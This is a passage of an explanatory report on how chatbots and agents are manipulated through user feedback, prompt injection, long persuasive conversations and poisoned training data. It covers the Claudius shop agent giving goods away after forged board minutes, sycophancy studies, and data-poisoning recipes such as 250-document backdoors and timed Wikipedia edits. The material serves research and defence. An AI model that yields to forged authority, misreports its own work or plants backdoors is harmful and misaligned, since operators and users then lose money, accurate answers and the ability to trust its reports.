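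Another method, which the researchers call soft filtering, gives every message a trust score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label for this message, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each gets. Suppose a user marks a message safe and the classifier assigns that label a probability of 30%. With α at 0.5, the message scores 0.6 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.25 if they average 0.2. A developer who removes everything below 0.5 would keep the message in the first case and remove it in the second.

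Ju and colleagues trained a new classifier on the data each filter left and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They weighted safe and unsafe messages equally, so guessing gives a 50% error rate.

| What the filter removes | Error with no trolls | Error when half the users mislabel most messages | Error when half the users submit only subtle unsafe text marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
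| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Individual messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| The worst users, and individual messages from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Messages with a low trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| All the troll data (perfect removal) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12% when trolls mislabelled most of their messages. Perfect removal of the trolls' messages would have cut it to 8% rather than 4%, because less data would be left for training. A single disagreement with the classifier may be the classifier's mistake, but a user who disagrees with it on eight messages out of ten is probably a troll. Filtering only by user is too crude, because it discards the messages that trolls labelled correctly and keeps the wrong labels of anyone below the cutoff.

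Filtering also removed some of what the helpers contributed. The combined filter caught 83% of the material it was meant to catch, but only 54% of what it removed was such material. When there were no trolls, it raised the error slightly, from 4% to 5%.

The last column of the table shows that filtering can increase the error. It covers what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtle unsafe text, such as an insult without any rude words, and always mark it safe. The error was 21% with no filter, but the combined filter raised it to 28% and removing whole users raised it to 38%.

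The filters rely on the classifier's label differing from the troll's, and here the two often match. The classifier was trained on no correctly labelled examples of such subtle text, so it tends to label it "safe" too. Filtering by example caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and most of what it removed came from helpers. This doesn't explain why removing whole users led to the highest error, even though it caught 63% of the trolls' messages and removed none from helpers. Ju and colleagues suggest that the lopsided labels may be part of the problem, but don't explain this result specifically.

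They consider such trolls realistic. The RONI defence for the SpamBayes spam filter had a similar weakness. It stopped crude attacks but missed one that looked like ordinary data.

The SafetyMix experiment was also very small. Each run used about 200 training messages, around ten per user, so it covered only about 20 users. The researchers kept it small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. They also tried the approach on 527 messages from real BlenderBot conversations, using an existing safety classifier to look for troll-like messages instead of wrong labels. Taking a person's other messages into account again worked better than judging each message alone.

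A troll could easily avoid leaving a history like that by opening a new account for every few ratings, which would give a user-level filter almost nothing to count. Ju and colleagues did not test this, and the trolls in SafetyMix had no way to adapt to the filter.

### BlenderBot 3x

For BlenderBot 3x, the retrained version, Xu and colleagues applied the filter that removes whole users to the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts whether people would call a reply good. The model was right 82.0% of the time with the filter and 80.7% without it.

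The gain is much smaller than in SafetyMix, probably because BlenderBot's users were far more honest than the simulated trolls. Paying people made a bigger difference. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels, roughly a quarter of the number of ratings the public had supplied, was right 88.8% of the time. Adding the filtered public ratings raised this only to 89.2%, and it lowered accuracy on a separate test of recognising unsafe messages from 90.4% to 87.6%. Xu and colleagues then raised the safety figure to 98.2% by adding existing collections of safe and unsafe text.

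The reward model then sorted BlenderBot's past replies into good and bad, and Meta used these labels for preference tuning. In the final comparison, 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies were good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. This shows that a developer can improve a chatbot using conversations that include plenty of abuse. Public ratings alone might not have been enough, since Meta also used the paid labels and safety data.

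Experiments on a smaller version of the chatbot tested some of these methods separately. Before this training, the reward model rated 83.3% of the chatbot's replies good. Training it to imitate everything users had written, which is roughly how people thought Tay had learned, lowered this to 79.0% even without a coordinated attack. Training directly on users' ratings gave 85.1%. Using those ratings to train a reward model, which then labelled all the replies, gave 89.5%, and adding paid labels and safety data to the reward model's training gave 90.4%. These scores favour the methods that used a reward model, because a similar model produced the scores.

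Learning from the reward model improved the smaller chatbot's replies on average, but its safety score in the most adversarial conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues then took conversations in which the chatbot had said something unsafe and trained it to suggest a change of subject instead. When it had only one stock sentence for this, it also used that sentence in harmless conversations, and the share of replies that the reward model rated good dropped to 39.7%. They then varied the wording to mention the topic, and added training to discourage the suggestion in harmless conversations. The safety score in the most adversarial conversations rose to 99.6%, with 90.4% of replies rated good. Meta nevertheless continued to use a separate safety program to check the chatbot's replies.

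## Changing a chatbot's behaviour through conversation alone, 2022 onwards

Trolls could change BlenderBot's answers to other people only if Meta later trained on what they had written. They could change its answers within their own conversations without any training, and users of later chatbots can do the same.

A model with fixed weights can still answer the same question differently when the text before it differs. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write the change like this:

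p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

Here p is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and c is the text that precedes the question in the conversation (∅ means there is none). For example, a user might argue with a chatbot at length until it approves of some action only 40 times out of 100, down from 90 at the start of the conversation. Anyone who opens a new conversation will still find that it approves 90 times out of 100.

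Users write much of the context a chatbot responds to, and the model doesn't firmly separate their words from the operator's instructions, so it may follow a user's false claim of authority instead of the real rules. The chatbot's own replies also become part of the context, so one concession makes another more likely. Training can add to the problem. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models respond when users challenge them, cites work by Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy partly to human raters who reward agreement.

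Changing a chatbot's behaviour through conversation usually affects only the user who does it. It can affect others if the chatbot posts in public or talks to several people in one conversation, and it can do lasting damage if the chatbot can spend money.

### remoteli.io and Sydney

Remoteli.io, a website that collects remote jobs, ran a Twitter bot on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The bot replied to tweets with general remarks about the advantages of remote work. In September 2022, Twitter users found that they could override the bot's instructions by putting their own in a tweet. Hundreds of people tried it before the bot went offline, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). In one reply, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded, the bot threatened to overthrow the president if he did not support remote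 work.

Willison had coined the term "prompt injection" only days earlier. He told Ars Technica that the damage depends on who sees the output, and that an injection probably doesn't matter if only the person using the tool sees it. The remoteli.io bot replied in public, as Tay had and as xAI's Grok later did on the same network, so one user's prank could embarrass the company.

Microsoft added Bing Chat, a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology, to its search engine in February 2023. Its conversations with users were private. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023), a New York Times columnist, describes talking with it for two hours. Early on, it refused to show him its rules and said it felt good about them. Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of their personality that people hide, and encouraged the chatbot to describe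 its own. It wrote that this self was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. After about an hour, it told him as a secret that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. It returned to the subject of its love even after he asked for help buying a rake.

The transcript helps explain some of this. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. The name had already leaked, and Roose had typed it in one of his first messages. The chatbot gave its speech about freedom after Roose asked it to imagine a self with such wishes. But Roose hadn't asked for a declaration of love and repeatedly tried to change the subject, so value manipulation is a poor description of the second hour. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he didn't know the cause, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

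Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tended to copy the tone of the person talking to it. Microsoft soon limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after every session. It said that most people found their answer within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It later raised the session limit to six.

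Clearing the context is an easy fix for a search engine, but it would not suit an agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) that has to retain last week's orders.

### Sales bots, a parcel firm and a prize fund

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-based assistant on its website. A visitor asked it to write computer code, which it did, and his screenshots spread. Another user then got it to agree to sell a car for $1. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) notes that the agreement was not legally binding. Fullpath, which supplied the bot, soon removed it from the dealer's site.

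The Autopian reported more than 3,000 attempts to hack the bot in one weekend. Fullpath's chief executive said that far more attempts had failed than succeeded. Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused to discuss anything except cars. Nobody published a success rate, and it cannot be calculated from the viral screenshots.

A month later, the British customer Ashley Beauchamp got the parcel firm DPD's support chatbot to swear, write a poem about how bad the company was, and call it "the worst delivery firm in the world". One post about it had 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. DPD blamed an error after a system update the previous day and disabled the AI part of the chat. If that is right, Beauchamp's requests were deliberate, but DPD's update had made it much easier to get these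 replies. DPD did not say what the update had changed.

Freysa, an AI agent released as a game on 22 November 2024, controlled a prize fund. Players paid a cryptocurrency fee for each message and tried to convince the agent to hand over the money. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one succeeded and collected about $47,000, as reported in The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024). The winner had misled the agent about what its payment function was for.

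Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, calls the Freysa game in effect a prompt injection challenge with a cash incentive. Players could read the agent's instructions and source code, which most attackers can't, but they paid for each attempt, and the price had passed $440 by the end. The agent resisted 481 of 482 messages, yet its one failure emptied the fund with a payment it could not take back.

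### Claudius, the shopkeeper

The fullest record of people talking an agent out of its instructions comes from a shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop, which had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. They called the agent Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, almost all of them Anthropic employees, on the workplace chat service Slack. The system prompt, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model's context.

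Anthropic reported in June 2025 that employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much worse at protecting its profits. Employees persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, reduce prices it had already quoted and give away goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Requests for tungsten had started as a joke and become a fashion. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them, and the shop's value fell most steeply because it bought cubes that it then sold at a loss.

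Claudius also made mistakes that customers did not cause. It did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told people to pay into an account it had made up. On 1 April, it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Nobody had tried to convince it that it was human, and Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

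Good advice did not change Claudius's behaviour for long either. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, use a web browser to compare suppliers, and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also added an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

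It is doubtful that the manager, Seymour Cash, helped the shop. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. It refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. These cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its manager. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

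Anthropic gives more credit to the compulsory checks. But it changed the model, tools and instructions during the same period, and its staff were getting tired of asking for discounts, so it is impossible to tell from the sales figures how much each change helped.

In another trick, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. During a vote on a name for the AI manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the manager with electing one and declared an employee, Mihir, the chief executive. Anthropic had to reinstate Seymour Cash.

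### The newsroom trial

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop. The older version, which still ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept to its rules while only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. The newspaper then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter, Katherine Long, convinced Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. Claudius then cut every price to zero after a colleague of hers cited a company rule he had made up and demanded that it stop charging.

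The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, according to The Wall Street Journal. Everyone in the newsroom dealt with the same agent and price list, so one person's argument changed what all the others paid.

The newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, took over after a week. At first, it rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then gave Claudius a forged company document and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

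Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context had filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. That is a plausible explanation for why it gave in after 140 messages, but less so for why it gave in after a set of forged papers. Another possible explanation is that the manager agent heard about the board's decision from the agent it was supposed to supervise. The newspaper does not describe either of them checking with a person. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, also told the newspaper that this model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. The losses may therefore overstate how easily the same tricks would work on an ordinary product.

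### Experiments on persuasion and drift

Claudius dealt with dozens of people at once, and nobody could rerun a week in the shop with one message removed to see what effect it had. Laboratory experiments are somewhat less realistic, but they can measure how much a conversation changes a model's answers.

Geng and colleagues asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then repeated the question. In some trials, the task was a ten-round conversation with another model that argued for the opposite view. These trials covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, each run three times. In the debate version, both models tried to persuade each other, while in the persuasion version only one did, using a set technique such as presenting information or appealing to empathy. The researchers also tested the models' behaviour with a task in which each available action implied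 a view. For instance, choosing a vegan restaurant would count as support for veganism.

| Model | Stated view changed after debate | Stated view changed after persuasion with information | Action changed after debate | Action changed after persuasion with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
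| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated views, while GPT-5 did the reverse. An operator who checks for manipulation by asking a model its opinion could therefore miss a change in what it does. Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the conversation for these two models and found that stated views changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

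In another version of the test, the models rated their agreement from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The researchers counted movement against a model's original view as positive, so a fall from 70 to 40 and a rise from 30 to 60 both score 30 points. After persuasion with information, GPT-5 moved by 29.4 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4 by 19.6.

Reading changed the models' stated views less than argument did. The researchers gave models up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and asked them 51 survey questions before and after. Of the six models in this part of the study, Grok 4 changed its answers most often, 27.2% of the time, while GPT-5 changed its answers 13.5% of the time. When models looked for material themselves, none changed more than 10.8% of its stated views.

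The researchers measured these percentages on difficult questions. They chose safety requests that one model had accepted and another had refused, and moral questions on which models from different companies often disagree. A model would presumably be less likely to change its answer on whether theft is wrong. A changed answer is not necessarily worse, since the other side may have had a good argument.

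Some tests ignore the possibility that a user has a good reason to disagree. In the debate part of SYCON Bench, a 2025 test, a simulated user repeats the same general disagreement for five rounds, and the test records when the model first gives way and how often it changes sides. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, argues that the user never supplies a valid reason, so a model that ignores all arguments gets a perfect score. An AI grader should change its mind when a student points out a real marking error, but not when the student merely complains.

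*Not One Belief* found that challenges that offered no argument or evidence made models give up correct factual answers, but neither these challenges nor asking again got them to correct wrong ones. A user who expresses doubt to test a chatbot's confidence may therefore make it less accurate.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) isolates the effect of one line stating the user's opinion by replaying the same conversation with and without it. In one arithmetic problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 had worked through 54 steps to reach 87 and correctly answered that this was smaller than 93.5. It kept that answer when the follow-up only asked for a final decision, but reversed it when the user said fairly confidently that the answer was wrong. The opinion alone could therefore cause the reversal, although one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

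The number of people who disagree also matters. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compared how often models changed their choice in a moral dilemma when all three other opinions opposed it and when one of the three supported it. A single supporter multiplied the odds of switching by 0.014 for GPT-4o and by 0.282 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If a model switched half the time under unanimous opposition, those ratios would reduce the rate to about 1.4% and 22%. Someone trying to change a model's choice has a large advantage if they can supply every opinion in the context.

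A user can also change a verdict without arguing. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgements of everyday conflicts from four models released in 2024 and 2025, keeping each moral conflict the same but changing how the story was told. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, superficial edits made no difference but a change in point of view reversed the verdict. Reversals were most common in morally ambiguous cases. Van Nuenen warns that outcomes may depend on how skilfully people present themselves, which would be a problem for any system that compares written applications.

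### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models resist some crude manipulation attempts better, but there is little evidence of a general improvement. Claudius did better with Sonnet 4.5 than with Sonnet 3.7, but it also had better tools and tighter procedures, and forged documents still deceived it. Vendo, a later Andon Labs agent, rejected a forged letter when about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break it in 2026. It also refused to buy firearms and marijuana (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), but even the first Claudius had turned down sensitive orders. The article does not name Vendo's model. Although Vendo resisted these attempts, it was unreliable in other ways, recording some items as bought when they weren't.

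A model's release date is a poor guide to how easily conversation can change its behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B in the same month, yet GPT-5 changed its stated view more than twice as often in the debates that Geng and colleagues ran. Persuasion can still work on models from 2026. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that models including Claude Opus 4.7 refused direct requests for scientifically false essays, but produced them on the same topics 50–80% of the time in five rounds of persuasion by another model.

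Resistance seems to depend more on what developers train for. *SPINE* (2026), which checked every five turns how often models had given way, found that they defended ethical positions better than factual corrections. It attributes this to safety training, which penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, while no equivalent training teaches them to defend a correct fact against a persistent user. Part of the gap arises because the test also counts answers that were wrong from the start, which were more common for facts. Still, the training explanation fits Claudius, which refused to help with harmful substances but had no special training in refusing discounts.

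*Not One Belief* cites two earlier studies of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found that it increased with model size and with training on human feedback, and Wei and colleagues found that further training on simple artificial examples reduced it. A larger model may therefore give in more easily if people have rewarded it for agreeing with them.

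## How much poisoned training data is needed: experiments since 2023

Poisoned training data can change a model for every user, unlike an argument in a single conversation. Researchers studying pretraining attacks generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. If that were true, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they train on the most text.

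Under a common rule, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens of text for every weight. A model with 600 million weights needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the text, the share in one 2024 experiment, would need 12 million tokens for the first model and 260 million for the second. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the amount of poisoned text needed did not grow in this way. In its experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for either model.

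### Getting material into a dataset

Most earlier experiments gave the attacker access to the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get that access.

One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired web domains that it still lists as sources. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, or of a similar collection, COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, depending on the dataset. Earlier research had found that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset could be enough for an attack to work, but the attacker in that research could also rewrite the captions, which the owner of a domain cannot do.

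The other way was to time an edit to Wikipedia. Volunteers revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, so a false statement added at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page for training. But Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when a given article will be copied. A false statement added just before then stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% in the 2024 experiment, so large datasets may have been vulnerable even under the old assumption.

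Both weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. The publisher of a list can add a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets developers reject any file that has changed since. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. The checks also reject pictures that have only been resized. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order or give volunteers time to correct them first. None of these measures protects against a page that was already malicious when it went online.

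### Poisoning instruction tuning

An attacker can also target fine-tuning, which uses far fewer examples than pretraining. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues attacked the stage at which a model learns to follow instructions from worked examples, which developers often collect from users and volunteers.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make language models judge any text favourably if it mentioned a chosen name, in this case "James Bond". They fine-tuned the models on roughly 5,000 examples of judging whether a text was positive or toxic, along with up to 400 poisoned examples. They tested the models on thirteen tasks absent from the training data, using negative texts with the name inserted. With 100 falsely labelled examples, a model with 3 billion weights misjudged 92.8% of these texts as positive. In one illustration of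 the attack, a poisoned model finds no threat in a statement that anyone who likes James Bond films deserves to be shot.

A human reviewer who checks the labels can easily spot false ones, so Wan and colleagues also tried poisoned examples with correct labels. They chose positive texts that repeated the name but that a model would mistake for negative. Training on such a text strongly pushes the model to associate the name with a positive verdict. These examples were less effective, with error rates of 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400, but a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to reject them.

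Larger models were easier to poison in this attack. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter one. A second attack tried to spoil the model's answers to any task that mentioned the name. The largest model was the most resistant to this attack, with its scores falling by 25.0 points on average, compared with 36.9 for the smallest.

This experiment poisoned 100 of 5,000 examples, about 2% of the data, and did not test whether a much smaller share would work. The poisoned examples changed a judgement the model made, which few later experiments attempted. An attacker could replace James Bond's name with a real person's, and a model that screened texts about people would then favour that person.

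### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models came in four sizes, and each had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through its training data. The researchers trained each configuration three times to allow for chance.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a made-up tag that served as the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the tag and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens are improbable. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. They counted the attack as successful if the tag raised the perplexity of the model's text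 by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack always failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many such documents an attacker would have needed to supply 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
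|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The effect varied somewhat across model sizes. In Anthropic's charts, the final increase in perplexity with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

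Clean text apparently does little to weaken the association between the tag and gibberish, presumably because the tag never appears in it. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack took hold after about the same number of poisoned documents each time. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean text, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern held within models of the same size.

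The researchers then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion weights. They took a copy from halfway through its original training and continued the training with text that switched from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the share. The backdoor took more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Training adjusts the model's weights once per batch, so the researchers suspect that a certain number of separate adjustments must include poisoned examples.

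They also poisoned fine-tuning. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers varied the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 out of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

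OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo behaved similarly when researchers fine-tuned it to switch to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number depended more on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest. An outsider would not know the developer's learning rate, so they could not work out the necessary number in advance.

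### From gibberish to values

The 250-document backdoor made a model useless when a tag was present, but did not give it new opinions or change whom it would help. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model bypass safety rules or insert flaws into code. It adds that it is unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would also be enough for such behaviour or for larger models. The largest model in the experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, while commercial models are trained on trillions.

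A change in values may also depend more on the share of poisoned text. No clean document contradicted what the poisoned documents taught about the tag, but someone who wanted a model to despise a religion would be competing with all the other training data about that religion. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to value manipulation, since operators train models to refuse harmful requests. But the models' behavior changed only when the trigger was present, and an attacker would have needed access to the fine-tuning data. Developers often buy such data from contractors, and it is less clear how easily an outsider could tamper with it than with text on the open web.

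Anthropic also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting a chosen page into the dataset, and anyone who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer.

### False medical claims

A medical experiment tested falsehoods that did contradict accurate text in the training data. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, describes how Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated the attack for a paper in *Nature Medicine*.

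Researchers chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications in the Pile, a public pretraining dataset that, according to TechSpot, contained more than 14 million references to these topics. They used GPT-3.5 to write convincing false articles, then trained models on copies of the dataset in which these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one field. The resulting models gave more false answers about the targeted topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

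The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of all training tokens. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers still contained false information. It doesn't give the rate for a model trained on the original dataset, and all language models make some medical errors, so it's unclear how much of the 7% the poisoning caused. NYU Langone, the hospital where the research team is based, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

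A share of 0.001% is still more than six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Alber, Yang and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the necessary share stays the same as the dataset grows. The 250-document result suggests that fewer articles might be enough, but that experiment used a trigger with no competing text in the training data, so the result may not apply to claims about real drugs.

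The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Such benchmarks typically use multiple-choice questions from across medicine, so a model that is wrong about a few topics loses few marks. It may also choose the right option but write something dangerous when answering in its own words. RONI, the spam-filter defence, missed targeted attacks for a similar reason.

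Adjusting the prompts and further instruction tuning did not repair the models. The team had more success with a program that checked medical phrases in the model's answers against a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The program does not change the poisoned weights, and it works only where there is an agreed set of facts. No comparable database exists for checking whether a model is fair to applicants.

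### Emergent misalignment

All of these attacks used training examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model's values could change even when the training data did not mention them. They fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

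*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) quotes 20% misaligned answers on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected, and 6% on 48 questions they fixed before the experiment. The 6% figure better indicates how broadly the model had changed, because nobody could have chosen those questions for their striking answers.

The same flawed code did little damage to the model's broader behavior when the training examples presented it as material for a security course. What the model learns therefore seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the code. A helpful assistant could write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, but wouldn't hide the flaws from a customer.

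Other training data can have a larger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The studies used different questions and training data, so the difference between GPT-4o's 6% and Llama's 40.7% does not mean that Llama is more susceptible.

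*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers an explanation based on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Certain patterns in these numbers correspond to a general character, or persona, and the relevant patterns were present before any fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these patterns throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had received no bad training, the rate rose as they increased the strength, to as much as 45.4%. On this account, training on narrow bad examples strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate.

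Removing and adding the patterns provided good evidence that the patterns can cause the behaviour. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the reason for the broad effect as an open question. It argues that the competing explanations rest on different training setups, so researchers cannot test them against one another.

The paper also objects to summing up the damage in a single rate, which does not distinguish a model that gives reckless advice from one that is hostile to people. Some of the bad answers may be ones the model already gave before fine-tuning. Others may be close to the training material, such as reckless pension advice from a model trained on risky financial advice. The paper therefore proposes comparing each model with its original version and with one fine-tuned on harmless examples of the same kind, across eight types of bad behaviour.

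The effect also varies greatly between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers after it. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow behaviour with less of the broad damage.

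Emergent misalignment could make an outsider's attack harder to spot, because a filter that looks for hateful text would pass flawed code or poor financial advice. But in the basic experiments, the fine-tuning data consisted of bad examples. Someone who slips a few hundred into a large, otherwise sound dataset has much less influence, so the rates above do not apply to that case.

### Detecting and removing the poison

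Ordinary tests of a finished model are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with a clean copy on eight standard tests, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

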